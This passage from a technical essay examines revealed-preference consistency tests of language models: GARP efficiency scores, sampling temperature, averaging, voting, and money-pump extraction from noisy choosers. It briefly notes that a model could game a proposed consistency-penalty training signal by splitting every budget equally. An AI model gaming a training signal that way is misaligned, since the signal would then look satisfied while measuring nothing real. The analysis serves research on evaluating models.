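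With a budget that buys 100 tokens of either asset, an agent with their utility function and a precision of 1 is about 63 times as likely to choose the safe split of 50 and 50 as to put everything on one asset, but it is almost as likely to choose 60 and 40 as 50 and 50. At a precision of 1/4, it is only 2.8 times as likely to choose the safe split as to put everything on one asset. Comparing an agent's score with those of simulated agents at several precisions shows roughly how noisy a utility maximiser would have to be to get the same score. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 only with people and with choosers who had no preferences.

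A random chooser is also a poor benchmark for a model that answers by habit. If a model answers "50 and 50" to every question, its efficiency score will still be 1 after we shuffle its answers between the budgets. The budgets therefore have no power against this model, even though they have high power against a uniformly random chooser.

### GPT-3.5 at three temperatures

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 budget tasks in four domains (risk, time, sharing with a stranger and food). At a temperature of 0, its mean efficiency score was at least 0.997 in every domain. They found no significant change in the scores when they raised the temperature to 0.5 and 1.

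The share of invalid responses did rise with temperature, to 4.7% at 0.5 and 9.8% at 1, and Chen and colleagues left these responses out of the analysis. The estimated preference parameter for how readily the model shifted money towards the cheaper good also varied significantly more from one set to the next at higher temperatures in all four domains, although its average stayed about the same. In the hotel experiment by Reusens and colleagues, average willingness to pay also barely changed with temperature, but the spread between runs depended heavily on the model.

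The wording of the tasks mattered much more than temperature. The standard prompt gave the return on each point, for example 0.8 dollars. One variation instead gave the number of points needed to earn a dollar, 1.25 in this example, which leaves the budget unchanged. In another, the model had to pick from a menu of 11 allocations on the budget line.

| Domain | Standard wording | Price wording reversed | Menu of 11 options |
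|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People's scores also fell under both changes, but by less. The menu can explain only a small part of the fall. With steps of ten points, an agent may be unable to choose its favourite split, but it can always choose one within five points. For an agent that prefers an equal split, an error of five points wastes only 0.5% of the budget.

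### What "insensitive to temperature" can mean

Chen and colleagues found no significant change, although their sample was probably large enough to detect a drop of 0.01. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, used the spread of Chen and colleagues' scores to calculate how many sets of tasks a similar experiment would need to detect a difference of that size. They found that 24 sets per condition would be enough in the risk domain and 18 in the sharing domain. Chen and colleagues had 100.

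A stable efficiency score doesn't mean the answers are stable. By the formula for overspending, a model that prefers an equal split will score at least 0.997 if its answers stay within about four points of that split. Temperature could have added errors this large to every answer without visibly changing the score.

Leaving out invalid responses also tends to raise the score. If one of the 25 answers is missing, the remaining 24 can contradict each other in fewer ways. If 9.8% of answers were missing at random, an average set would keep about 244 of its 300 pairs of answers. Dropping every set with an invalid response would avoid this problem, but could still remove the runs most affected by noise.

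Asking the questions in sequence may also affect the scores. Chen and colleagues sent the 25 questions one after another without interruption to reduce variation in the answers. If a model can see its earlier answers, it can copy the pattern it started with. A random choice early in the conversation then acts as persistent noise, making answers agree within a set but follow different patterns across sets. This would produce stable scores with more varied preferences, which is what Chen and colleagues found at higher temperatures. But small independent errors could also have spread out the preference estimates, so the result doesn't show which kind of noise was responsible.

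GPT-3.5 may also have followed a simple rule. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function with a weight α on one of the two payoffs and a curvature ρ. If both are 0.5, the agent maximises the sum of the square roots of the two payoffs. With returns of M and N per point, and a and b points on the two goods, its best allocation satisfies

$$\sqrt{\frac{M}{a}}=\sqrt{\frac{N}{b}}\quad\text{so}\quad\frac{a}{b}=\frac{M}{N}$$

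An agent with α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5 divides its points in proportion to the returns in the prompt. The pooled estimates for GPT-3.5 were close to these values in all four domains, with α between 0.501 and 0.512 and ρ between 0.466 and 0.520. In one published sample answer, the model faced returns of 0.8 for itself and 0.2 for a stranger, and allocated 80 points to itself and 20 to the stranger.

An agent that follows this rule exactly will score 1 on any set of budgets, because the rule maximises a well-behaved utility function. An agent that always puts the same number of points on each good will also score 1, because it behaves like a Cobb-Douglas consumer. Neither agent needs to care about money, meat or tomatoes. If the tokens that carry out the rule have probabilities close to 1, raising the temperature to 1 will rarely change them.

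Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT-3.5 responded to prices by correlating relative quantities with relative prices, and found average correlations between −0.951 and −0.992. But a model that always split its budget evenly between two goods would have a correlation of exactly −1, because the same money buys less of a good when its price rises. This check therefore can't detect a model that ignores prices when dividing its budget. The estimated curvature is better evidence that GPT-3.5 responded to prices, since a constant even split would give a curvature of 0.

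Chen and colleagues suggest that the reversed wording led the model to fall back on equal splits, which are common in text about sharing money. But equal splits alone would have scored 1, so the low scores must come from unequal splits. The model may have used different rules on different budgets.

Fixed rules would also be a problem for training. Andrews proposes using 1 minus the efficiency score as a penalty when training language models, but a model could reduce this penalty to zero by dividing every budget equally. He recommends the penalty only alongside other training signals.

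### Budget experiments since 2023

In 2025, Wang and colleagues ran the risk and sharing tasks on four newer models, with 100 sets of 25 tasks in each domain. They left every model at its default temperature.

| Model | Temperature | Risk | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.7 | 0.980 | 0.994 |

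GPT-4o had the highest temperature but scored better than the two small models, so differences in temperature can't explain this ranking. The same temperature can produce very different amounts of noise in different models, as in the portfolio experiment by Buchanan and Foster. All four models scored significantly higher than simulated random choosers.

Wang and colleagues replaced invalid answers until they had 25 valid ones, which avoids comparing sets of different sizes. Only Llama gave invalid answers. Each question came with the preceding dialogue, so the models could also copy their earlier answers. Putting all 25 tasks in a single prompt lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen but not those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek. A menu of 21 options also lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen.

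Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used a harder test. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose from 100 combinations of answers to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. The combinations lay on a budget line, so changing one answer limited the others. Since a random selection of 100 might leave out the combination that a consistent model would choose, Seror didn't require a perfect score. He compared each model with simulated choosers that picked at random from the same menus.

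Only seven of the 39 models scored higher than 95% of the random choosers, and about two would do so by luck if all 39 were choosing at random. One of the seven was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, while many larger models did not reach that threshold. A score close to 1 on 25 two-good budgets is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on a larger set of less familiar trade-offs.

Neither of these experiments compared temperatures. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published economic experiments on language models and found that two, including the one by Chen and colleagues, had tried several temperatures and found no significant differences. Temperature has a practical upper limit. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) varied it from 0 to 1.8 in a study of demand for nappies, and the model produced nonsense above 1.8.

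Helzner's experiment with insurance claims and urns is a more informative test of temperature because it estimates the noise directly. His sensitivity parameter is 0 for an agent that ignores expected utility and rises without limit as the agent's choices become more reliable. An efficiency score can't exceed 1, so two agents that both pass GARP get the same score even if one is much noisier.

### What the score measures

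Echenique (2021) argues in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* that a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an agent wastes 20% of its income, though many economists describe it that way. Waste implies that the agent could have been equally well off spending less, but no utility function fits its choices, so it isn't clear what "equally well off" would mean.

An efficiency score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that the agent could have bought the same bundles for 20% less. In one of Echenique's examples, an agent spends 1 on each of two days and scores 0.8. Buying both bundles at the second day's prices would have cost 1.8, a saving of 10%. Buying each bundle on the other day would have cost 1.3, a saving of 35%.

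Polisson and Quah's limit on overspending is a more careful version of the waste interpretation because it concerns only the worst budget. An agent can score 0.8 across 25 budgets while wasting almost nothing on 24 of them.

Echenique's other objection is that the score may not distinguish a stable agent from an unstable one. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same two sets of preferences. They spend 90% of the budget on the second good under the first set, and 90% on the first good under the second set. Over ten periods with alternating prices, Alice uses the first set nine times and the second set once, while Bob switches every period. Both score 0.8, because a single contradictory pair of choices is enough to lower the score that far.

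We can repeat the experiment with a language model and average the scores. Suppose that Alice and Bob each draw one of two sets of preferences at random in each period. Alice uses her less common set 10% of the time, and Bob uses each set half the time. With ten budgets, Alice's mean score is 0.918 and Bob's is 0.812, so the averages show that Alice is more stable. With 50 budgets, the means are 0.814 and 0.800. The longer test is better at detecting random choosers, but it nearly erases the difference between an agent that rarely uses its second set of preferences and one that uses it half the time.

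Efficiency scores can even rank agents in the wrong order. Echenique constructs a case with four goods in which an agent's score rises from about 0.42 to 0.50 as its two sets of preferences move further apart. He also warns against treating equal differences in the score as equal differences in rationality. In his example, the change in preferences behind a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 can be very different from the change behind a rise from 0.80 to 0.85.

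One defence of the score, which Echenique credits to Paweł Dziewulski, uses just-noticeable differences: the score reflects a consumer's inability to tell similar bundles apart. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) describes the same idea as thick indifference curves. On this account, a consumer with a score of 0.98 has stable preferences but can't see small differences. This is a more natural description than saying the consumer wastes 2% of their money.

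This account doesn't fit sampling noise very well. A consumer with a fixed threshold never makes errors larger than the threshold, so its score can't fall below a certain level, however long the test is. Under the logit choice rule, every option has some chance of being chosen, so bad options will be chosen if the experimenter asks often enough. The agent at a temperature of 0.1 in the earlier example would seem to have a threshold of almost zero after two questions and of nearly 20% after 50.

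## What averaging and majority voting do to measured consistency

An experimenter who puts the same questions to a language model 100 times has to turn 100 sets of answers into one result. There are four common ways to do it:

- Score each run: treat one answer per question as a complete record, score it, and average the scores.
- Average the allocations: average all the answers to each budget, then score the averages as if one agent had bought them.
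- Take a vote: keep only the most common answer to each question and score those answers.
- Pool the draws: put every answer into one long record and score it once.

The model from the first section shows how much the choice matters. At prices (1, 2) it answers (20, 40) in 40% of draws and (60, 20) in the rest, and at prices (2, 1) it gives the mirror image. With many draws, the four procedures produce these efficiency scores:

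| Procedure | What the experimenter scores | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Score each run | One bundle per budget; 16% of runs violate GARP | 0.968 on average |
| Average the allocations | (44, 28) and (28, 44) | 1 |
| Take a vote | (60, 20) and (20, 60) | 1 |
| Pool the draws | All four bundles | 0.8 |

Wang and colleagues scored each run and reported the mean, which estimates how consistent a single run is. Extra runs make the estimate more precise but don't systematically raise or lower it. The results of the other three procedures depend on the number of draws.

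### Pooling and averaging move the score in opposite directions

An agent with no preferences might spend a uniformly random share of its 100 on good one each day. On the two budgets above, it violates GARP if that share is at most a third on the first day and at least two-thirds on the second. Each of these events has a probability of 1/3, so the agent fails in 1/9 of runs.

If the experimenter draws two answers per budget and averages them, the average is at most a third when the two shares add up to at most 2/3, which has a probability of (2/3)²/2 = 2/9. By symmetry, the second day's condition has the same probability, so the chance of a violation falls to 4/81, or 4.9%. Pooling the same answers raises the chance, because one low share on the first day and one high share on the second are enough for a violation.

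| Draws per budget | Violations, each run scored | Violations, draws averaged | Violations, draws pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 4.9% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 2.8% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 1.7% | 64.4% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 0.1% | 96.6% |

With ten draws per budget, the agent's mean efficiency score is 0.98 if we score each run separately, above 0.999 if we average the draws before scoring, and 0.70 if we pool all the draws.

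Pooling lowers the score, as adding budgets does, because extra answers can create contradictions but can't remove them. As the number of draws grows, the probabilities of the answers matter less, and the score approaches the worst that any combination of possible answers could produce. Suppose an agent splits its budget equally 98% of the time, spends everything on good one 1% of the time, and spends everything on good two 1% of the time. One run in 10,000 contains a violation. With 500 draws per budget, the pooled record has a 99% chance of containing a violation, which lowers its score to 0.5. A pooled score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of draws, and it isn't comparable with the score of a person who answered each question once.

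### Becker's random consumer

Averaging moves the random agent's budget share towards one half at any prices, as if the agent were maximizing the Cobb-Douglas utility function from the previous section. The agent therefore looks perfectly rational, even though it has no preferences.

In 1962, the economist Gary Becker made a related argument about consumers who pick a point on their budget line at random, with every point equally likely. When a good's price rises, the budget line shifts toward bundles with less of that good, so on average the consumers buy less of it. The economics blog Fresh Economic Thinking quotes Becker's conclusion that downward-sloping demand comes from a general principle covering "a wide class of irrational behavior as well".

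Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows that the uniform distribution isn't necessary. Let the consumer have income I and spend a random share α, with mean ᾱ, on good x. Average purchases are then

$$\bar x=\frac{\bar\alpha I}{p_x},\qquad \bar y=\frac{(1-\bar\alpha)I}{p_y}$$

This is the demand of a Cobb-Douglas consumer who always spends the share ᾱ on good x. It satisfies GARP because it maximises a utility function. It also satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference, which rules out contradictions between two purchases. With only two goods, the weak axiom alone implies GARP, as the survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) explains.

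The proof assumes that the distribution of α is the same at all prices. If it isn't, averaging can make the record less consistent. Suppose the share of its budget that the agent spends on good one is uniform between 0 and 50% at prices (1, 2) and between 50% and 100% at prices (2, 1). Single runs violate GARP 44% of the time and have a mean score of 0.926. As more runs are averaged, the shares converge to 25% and 75%, which violate GARP and score 0.875. So averaging removes the inconsistency of an agent that ignores prices but preserves a systematic tendency to buy more of whichever good is more expensive.

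Economists also use Becker's random consumer as a benchmark for the power of a test. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used it this way, and argues that defending rational choice theory as an "as if" description has been bad for experimental design. An experimenter who averages 100 of a language model's allocations per budget before testing GARP must average the simulated random choosers' allocations too. Almost all of these choosers will then pass, so the test will have almost no power.

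### When average demand is consistent

Averaging can also create violations when every run is consistent. Consider two shoppers, each with 100 to spend.

| | At prices (1, 2) | At prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper A | (0, 50) | (30, 40) |
| Shopper B | (40, 30) | (50, 0) |
| Average | (20, 40) | (40, 20) |

Each shopper satisfies GARP, because shopper A couldn't have afforded (30, 40) on the first day, when it cost 110, and shopper B couldn't have afforded (40, 30) on the second. But their average choices are the contradictory bundles from the first section, which score 0.8. If a language model picks one of these shoppers with equal chances at the start of each run and acts as that shopper throughout, every run will score 1 and only the averages will fail. If it picks again for each question, a quarter of runs will combine (0, 50) with (50, 0), and the mean score will be 0.875.

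Economists who study how consumers' demand adds up look for conditions that prevent this. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024) describes the classic results of Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu as showing that, without such conditions, aggregate demand inherits no properties of individual behaviour.

*Revealed Preference and Aggregation* (Shafer, 1977) gives a condition that could apply to language models. If the distribution of income is fixed and each consumer's purchases grow in proportion to income, aggregate demand satisfies the weak axiom whenever every individual's demand does. A budget experiment fixes the distribution by giving every draw the same income. But the requirement that purchases grow in proportion to income restricts preferences, and shoppers A and B can't both meet it.

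Another condition concerns incomes instead of preferences. In *On the "Law of Demand"*, Hildenbrand (1983) assumes that all consumers have the same demand function, which satisfies the weak axiom, and that higher levels of spending are always less common than lower ones. Market demand then slopes downwards, and under a further condition it satisfies the weak axiom too. This result doesn't help with 100 draws at a single budget, because the draws all have the same income.

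Consumers' differences can also cancel out. In a comment on a model by Jean-Michel Grandmont, the economist John Quah shows that when a price changes, some consumers can spend a larger share of their money on the good and others a smaller share, so that the average share barely moves. The average then looks like Cobb-Douglas demand, although individual consumers may respond strongly to the price.

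Even if average demand passes every consistency test, the preferences it reveals may not be those of any individual. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) distinguishes a positive representative consumer, whose preferences explain average purchases, from a normative one, whose welfare also tracks individuals' average welfare. Average demand isn't enough to tell them apart, but data on the variance of demand allow some tests. This is a reason to publish the spread of a language model's allocations at each budget along with the mean.

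### Voting as a form of cooling

When the model chooses between two options, the usual way to combine draws is a majority vote. If the better option has choice probability p, it wins a vote of n draws, where n is odd, with probability

$$P_n=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

At a score gap of 1 and a temperature of 1, p is 73%, and a majority of five votes picks the better option 87.6% of the time. A single draw would need a temperature of 0.51 to do as well. Voting only approximates a lower temperature, because the equivalent temperature depends on the gap. Five votes match a single draw at a temperature of 0.53 when the gap is 0.1 and 0.43 when the gap is 3, so voting sharpens clear preferences more than near ties.

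Majority voting, like lowering the temperature, does not remove position bias. If the model usually picks the first option regardless of its content, a vote over answers sampled with the options in one order will pick the first option almost every time.

For a model that reasons before answering, majority voting and lowering the temperature can favour different options. The reasoning model in the third section chose A 47% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99% of the time at 0.1. A majority vote over many samples at a temperature of 1 would therefore choose B, while a single sample at 0.1 would almost always be A.

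Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, measured transitivity using the model's more likely answer to each comparison. For each pair of items, they drew an arrow showing which one the model preferred with a probability of at least one half, which is the result a majority vote over unlimited samples would give. They then computed how often a random set of five items contained no cycle. Random answers would produce no cycle in 12% of sets. On summary comparisons, Mistral 7B produced no cycle in 95% of sets when it answered directly but in 65% when it reasoned first. Most of the other models also did worse with reasoning.

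Liu and colleagues suggest that the standards used in the reasoning varied across comparisons. The way they recorded answers could also have contributed. A direct answer comes with a probability, so the one-half threshold removes its sampling noise, but a reasoned answer has to be sampled. If they used one reasoned answer per pair, they were partly comparing a majority vote with a single sample.

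They also found that models whose choices were more transitive gave the same answer more often across ten reasoned answers at a temperature of 0.7. Differences in noise alone would produce this correlation, because a less noisy model repeats its choices more often and makes fewer cyclic ones. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the models differ in how well ordered their preferences are.

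### Cycles that vanish and cycles that harden

Majority voting can create inconsistency as well as remove it. The agent from the fourth section, which follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB with equal probability, produces a cycle in almost every large vote. This is Condorcet's voting paradox. Chawla and colleagues trace the idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections, and credit Kenneth May with extending it to random preferences in 1954.

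If the agent keeps one ranking for a whole run, no run will contain a cycle, but the majority votes will. The table shows the results when it draws a new ranking for every comparison, alongside those for an agent with one ordering (utilities of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1) and an agent that flips coins.

| Votes per pair | One noisy ordering | Three circular orderings | Coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
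| 1 | 13% | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50% | 25% |
| 25 | under 0.01% | 88% | 25% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 99.9% | 25% |

Telling these agents apart would take a fair number of runs with one vote per pair, but only a few with 25. Cycles that disappear as votes accumulate were probably noise around one ordering. If the same cycle becomes more frequent instead, no single ordering predicts the agent's more likely choice on every pair.

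Neither result shows how many orderings the agent has. An agent that follows ABC 60% of the time and CBA 40% of the time, drawing afresh for each comparison, cycles in 24% of single-draw runs. Large votes always give ABC, which removes the cycles but also hides the second ordering. Cycles that harden under voting can come from several orderings, but they can also come from position bias, a preference for certain letters, or the independent lotteries that Rubinstein and Segal studied.

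The test also takes more draws when options are nearly tied. At a score gap of 0.1, the better option wins about 60% of majority votes over 25 draws, and each vote needs about 1,100 draws for it to win 95% of the time. With fewer draws, an agent with three nearly equal options looks like the coin-flipper in the last column.

With many options, cycles somewhere in the data are almost unavoidable. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies votes among people who rank a model's responses. If each person draws a ranking at random, the chance of a cycle among n responses is at least

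$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

where the c's are positive constants, so it approaches certainty as n grows. The same form of bound holds under the Luce model, in which the rankings scatter around one ordering. A count of cycles among 50 items is therefore weak evidence for several orderings. It is more informative to take the cycles found in one batch of draws and check whether they recur in another.

Some methods of combining answers can't produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues repair noisy training data by ranking items by their wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and then rewriting every comparison to fit the ranking. This procedure would produce a consistent ranking even from coin flips. After they flipped 10% of the labels at random, 87.6% of five-item sets were free of cycles, and the repair raised this to 100%.

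### Why repeats at low temperature add little evidence

Repeating a question helps estimate the model's choice probability for that exact prompt. It cannot reveal a bias caused by something that stays the same across the repeats, such as the wording. At low temperatures almost all the answers are identical, so repeats add almost no information.

Suppose half of all wordings of a question give option A a score advantage of 1, and the other half give B the same advantage. An experimenter wants to know how often the model chooses A over all wordings but asks n times with only one of them. Those answers are worth

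$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

answers to separately chosen wordings, where ρ is the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences between wordings. At a temperature of 1, ρ is 0.21, and 100 repeats are worth 4.5 answers. At a temperature of 0.1, ρ is almost 1, and 100 repeats are worth one. A standard error calculated from all 100 would be close to zero, even though the experimenter would have got the opposite answer with half of the other wordings.

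Of the 12 economic experiments on language models that Wang and colleagues reviewed, three used a temperature of 0, where repeated answers differ only through rounding. *Artificial Finance* (2025) put 14 questions to its models in 100 separate sessions each, at a temperature of 0.7. On some questions, every model had the same median answer, and the study suggests that the models may have answered deterministically or failed to represent uncertainty. Medians can't show either, because 51 identical answers out of 100 fix the median whatever the other 49 are. The full distributions would show how much the answers varied.

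Varying the wording is a better use of the same number of queries. Andrews recommends writing each choice problem in several ways and testing all the answers together, so that contradictions between wordings count as violations. Because this pools the answers, the score will tend to fall as the experimenter adds wordings, so every model in a comparison has to get the same number of wordings.

Mazeika and colleagues tested how their aggregates depended on sampling. They collected ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1, then repeated the utility fit for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at other temperatures. The mean utilities correlated above 0.99 across temperatures, and GPT-4o's were more sensitive to the number of draws. The correlation supports a stable pattern of utilities, but it doesn't show that the amount of noise stayed the same, because multiplying every utility by the same positive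 number leaves a correlation unchanged.

### What a single user receives

Averages and majority votes describe a set of answers, but a user normally gets only one. If a model chooses A over B with a probability of 73%, the result of a large majority vote is A, but 27% of users get B, and two users who ask the same question get different answers 39% of the time. Similarly, a counterparty who deals one answer at a time with the agent whose utilities are 2, 1 and 0 would see cycles in 13% of runs, even though majority votes of 25 answers would almost never show one.

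An average can describe an answer that no user receives. If a model is equally likely to put everything on one good or everything on the other, its average allocation is an even split, which has a consistency score of 1. But individual runs violate GARP a quarter of the time, and their mean score is 0.875.

Pooling answers across presentation orders hides a position bias that still affects individual users. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, it picked whichever was option A. In both orders, it chose the money when the amount was 10,000 dollars and the car when it was 1,000. They conclude that the model picks A to express indifference, and treat such answers as a 50% preference for each option. Across a wide range of models, this made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices they hadn't been fitted to. But a user who always lists the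 3,000 dollars first will get that answer every time, and someone who controls the order can decide which option the model picks.

Chawla and colleagues show that aggregates can also make comparisons between models misleading. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings, but some of their component orderings differed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had dissimilar overall rankings but shared some components. Two users could therefore get conflicting moral advice from models with similar overall rankings.

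Majority voting is the right way to measure consistency if the product itself returns a majority answer. Users of a service that draws five answers and returns the majority get the 2.6% cycle rate in the table, so an experimenter should score the service on votes of five. Votes of 101 would make it look more consistent than it is if the model has one noisy ordering, and less consistent if the model has three orderings that together form a cycle.

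## How much a trader can extract from a noisy chooser

A trader who deals with a language model one answer at a time benefits from its sampling noise. Suppose the trader offers to swap the agent's item for an equally good one, for a small fee. An agent that always takes the better option refuses, but one that follows the logit choice rule sometimes accepts, and the trader can keep asking. At the most profitable fee, the trader earns an average of about 0.28 times the agent's temperature per offer.

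### The most profitable fee

Measure the fee f in units of utility, so that accepting is worth f less than refusing. At a temperature of T, the agent accepts with probability 1/(1 + e^(f/T)). The extraction rate, meaning the trader's expected gain per offer, is therefore

$$R(f)=\frac{f}{1+e^{f/T}}$$

A higher fee brings in more money each time the agent pays, but the agent pays less often. At a temperature of 1:

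| Fee | Agent accepts | Extraction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 1.28 | 22% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.07 |

To find the peak, write x for f/T and set the derivative to zero. This gives 1 + e^x = xe^x, or (x − 1)e^x = 1, which holds at x ≈ 1.278. At that fee the extraction rate is

$$R=\frac{Tx}{xe^{x}}=Te^{-x}=T(x-1)\approx 0.278\,T$$

Halving the temperature halves both the best fee and the extraction rate, and both approach zero as the temperature does. The trader doesn't need to know the temperature precisely, because charging half or twice the best fee still earns at least 66% of the maximum.

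A shop faces the same problem when it sets a price for customers who follow the logit choice rule. *Optimal Pricing under Mixed Logit Choice* (2016) gives the price that maximises revenue as

$$p^*=\frac{1+W(e^{\mu-1})}{\beta}$$

where μ is the product's value relative to buying nothing, β is the sensitivity to price, and W(y) is the number w for which we^w = y. An exchange of equal value has μ = 0 and β = 1/T, so the best fee is again 1.28T. For a single product, the condition p = 1/(β(1 − q)) in *Constrained Triple-Head Price Optimization (C3PO) Network for Discrete-Choice Models* (2026), where q is the probability of a sale, gives the same answer.

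A language model's noise, in units of utility, is its sampling temperature divided by the scale κ. We can use Buchanan and Foster's estimates of κ if we treat one percentage point of return as one unit of utility and ignore label bias. At a temperature of 1, the trader's most profitable fee for Gemma 4 31B would be about 0.9 points of return, and the model would lose an average of 0.19 points per offer. Llama 3.1 8B would accept a fee of 10 points 40% of the time and lose an average of 4 points per offer. Both models scored 1.000 on monotonicity, but that test checks only which portfolio the model is more likely to choose.

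### Persistent noise, memory and the number of offers

The derivation assumes that the agent draws fresh noise at every offer. If it instead drew noise once for each item and kept it, its ranking would be fixed. An agent that held A but valued B more would pay to switch to B and would never pay to switch back to A. Even a trader who could see exactly how much more the agent valued B would earn only 0.69T on average, and only once. Against fresh noise, the trader expects to earn more than that in three offers.

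This protection works only if the noise is tied to the items. If a model favours whichever option comes first, the trader can list "accept" first in every offer. A bias equal to T makes μ equal to 1, which raises the best fee to 1.57T and doubles the extraction rate to 0.57T. At a temperature of zero, the trader can still collect almost the full value of the bias every time.

The derivation also assumes that the agent has no memory. An agent that remembers holding A with more money could refuse any trade that leads back to A, so it would pay at most once, for the move from A to B. Memory doesn't help a model that copies its first answer. At a fee of 1.28T, such a model would pay at every offer in 22% of conversations and never pay in the rest, so the average loss per offer would still be 0.28T.

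The loss grows with the number of offers. Over 100 offers the trader expects to earn 28T, with a standard deviation of about 5T. In a footnote to *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes a pump that takes the agent's money only with some probability, while the exploiter still risks nothing. The trader here also risks nothing, since a refusal costs the trader no money.

The trader can also put several paid exchanges in one offer. Under the logit choice rule, each extra option gets its own noise draw, so the chooser is more likely to prefer at least one of them to refusing. With ten equally good paid exchanges in the offer, the extraction rate rises to 1.16T.

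### Paying for nothing and paying to swap

A trader can extract money from a noisy chooser without offering a second item. Under the logit choice rule, only the difference in utility matters, so an agent that holds A is as likely to pay a fee to keep it as to pay the same fee to exchange it for an equally good B. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) describes a logit chooser of this kind as optimising but liable to choose a dominated outcome, which here means keeping A but having less money.

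However, an agent never pays to keep A if it draws a complete ranking before each choice and every ranking it might draw places more money above less. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) similarly notes that an agent never chooses one lottery over another if every utility function it might draw ranks the first one lower. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) draws the same contrast between randomly drawn utility functions, which always respect dominance, and noise added to each option, which may not.

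People seem closer to the second kind of agent. In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (1998), Loomes and Sugden had participants answer each decision problem twice. A model with additive noise predicted more dominated choices than people made, while a model with randomly drawn preferences could not explain the few they did make. In *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (2002), Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden fitted several models to the choices of 92 people who each faced 90 problems. The model that fit best combined randomly drawn preferences with occasional "trembles", in which a person picks either option with equal chance. Trembles became less common as people gained experience.

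Trembles are rare but can be very expensive. An agent that trembles 2% of the time accepts at least 1% of all offers, however high the fee. A fee of 100 earns the trader an average of at least 1 per offer, and a fee of 10,000 earns at least 100. The loss is limited only by how much money the agent has. Under the logit choice rule, the trader's best fee is finite because the chance of acceptance falls exponentially as the fee rises. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 would remove a 1% chance of acceptance, but it wouldn't protect a logit chooser from a fee of 1.28T, which the chooser accepts 22% of the time.

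Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study agents who look at one earlier buyer of a lottery and buy it if that person did well. Suppose a lottery gains 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 20. Such an agent will buy it 90% of the time and lose 1.1 on average per purchase. The trader can make the rare loss larger without making the agent less likely to buy.

An agent that always prefers more money can still pay to swap two items back and forth. Suppose that before each offer it draws one of two rankings with equal chance, one in which B is worth 1 more than A and one in which A is worth 1 more than B. If a trader charges just under 1 per swap, the agent accepts half of all offers on average, whichever item it holds, and loses about 0.5 per offer. A rule against dominated trades wouldn't stop this, because A and B are different items, so no single trade is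 dominated.

Whether this agent is being exploited depends on why its ranking changes. If its tastes really change, it is paying for something it wants at the time. Suppose the difference in value between the two items follows the same distribution as the noise in the logit choice rule. At a fee of 1.28T, the agent then gains 0.25T per offer net of the fee, judged by its tastes at the time. If the changes are errors, it loses 0.28T per offer. The agent makes the same choices in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether it is being exploited. Gustafsson's money pumps avoid this problem because they hold the agent's preferences constant.

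### Good trades refused

Noise also makes the agent refuse trades that would benefit it. If a free exchange is worth g to the agent, it refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(g/T)), so its expected loss is

$$\frac{g}{1+e^{g/T}}$$

This is the same formula as for the fee, so its maximum is also 0.28T. A logit chooser's expected loss on any choice between two options is therefore at most 0.28T, whether or not the other party is hostile.

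A noisy agent can lose nearly as much when no one is trying to exploit it. Suppose it receives random offers whose values are spread evenly between −3 and 3. An exact chooser accepts every good offer and refuses the rest, gaining 0.75 per offer on average. A noisy chooser at a temperature of 1 gains 0.54. The 0.21 difference is three-quarters of what a trader charging the best fee could take. Half of this loss comes from refusing good offers, so an experiment that counts only the bad trades a model accepts would miss that half.

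### Four kinds of chooser

Noise has a different effect on an agent with circular preferences. If the agent values each item in the circle g more than the one before, then at temperature T it accepts an offer to move to the next item for a fee f with probability 1/(1 + e^((f−g)/T)). When g is 1.69 and T is 1, it accepts two-thirds of offers with a fee of 1. In the table, the ordered agent values the items equally and prefers more money, and both noisy agents have a temperature of 1.

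| Agent | Loss per offer at a fee of 1 | Loss per offer at the trader's best fee |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered and exact | 0 | 0 |
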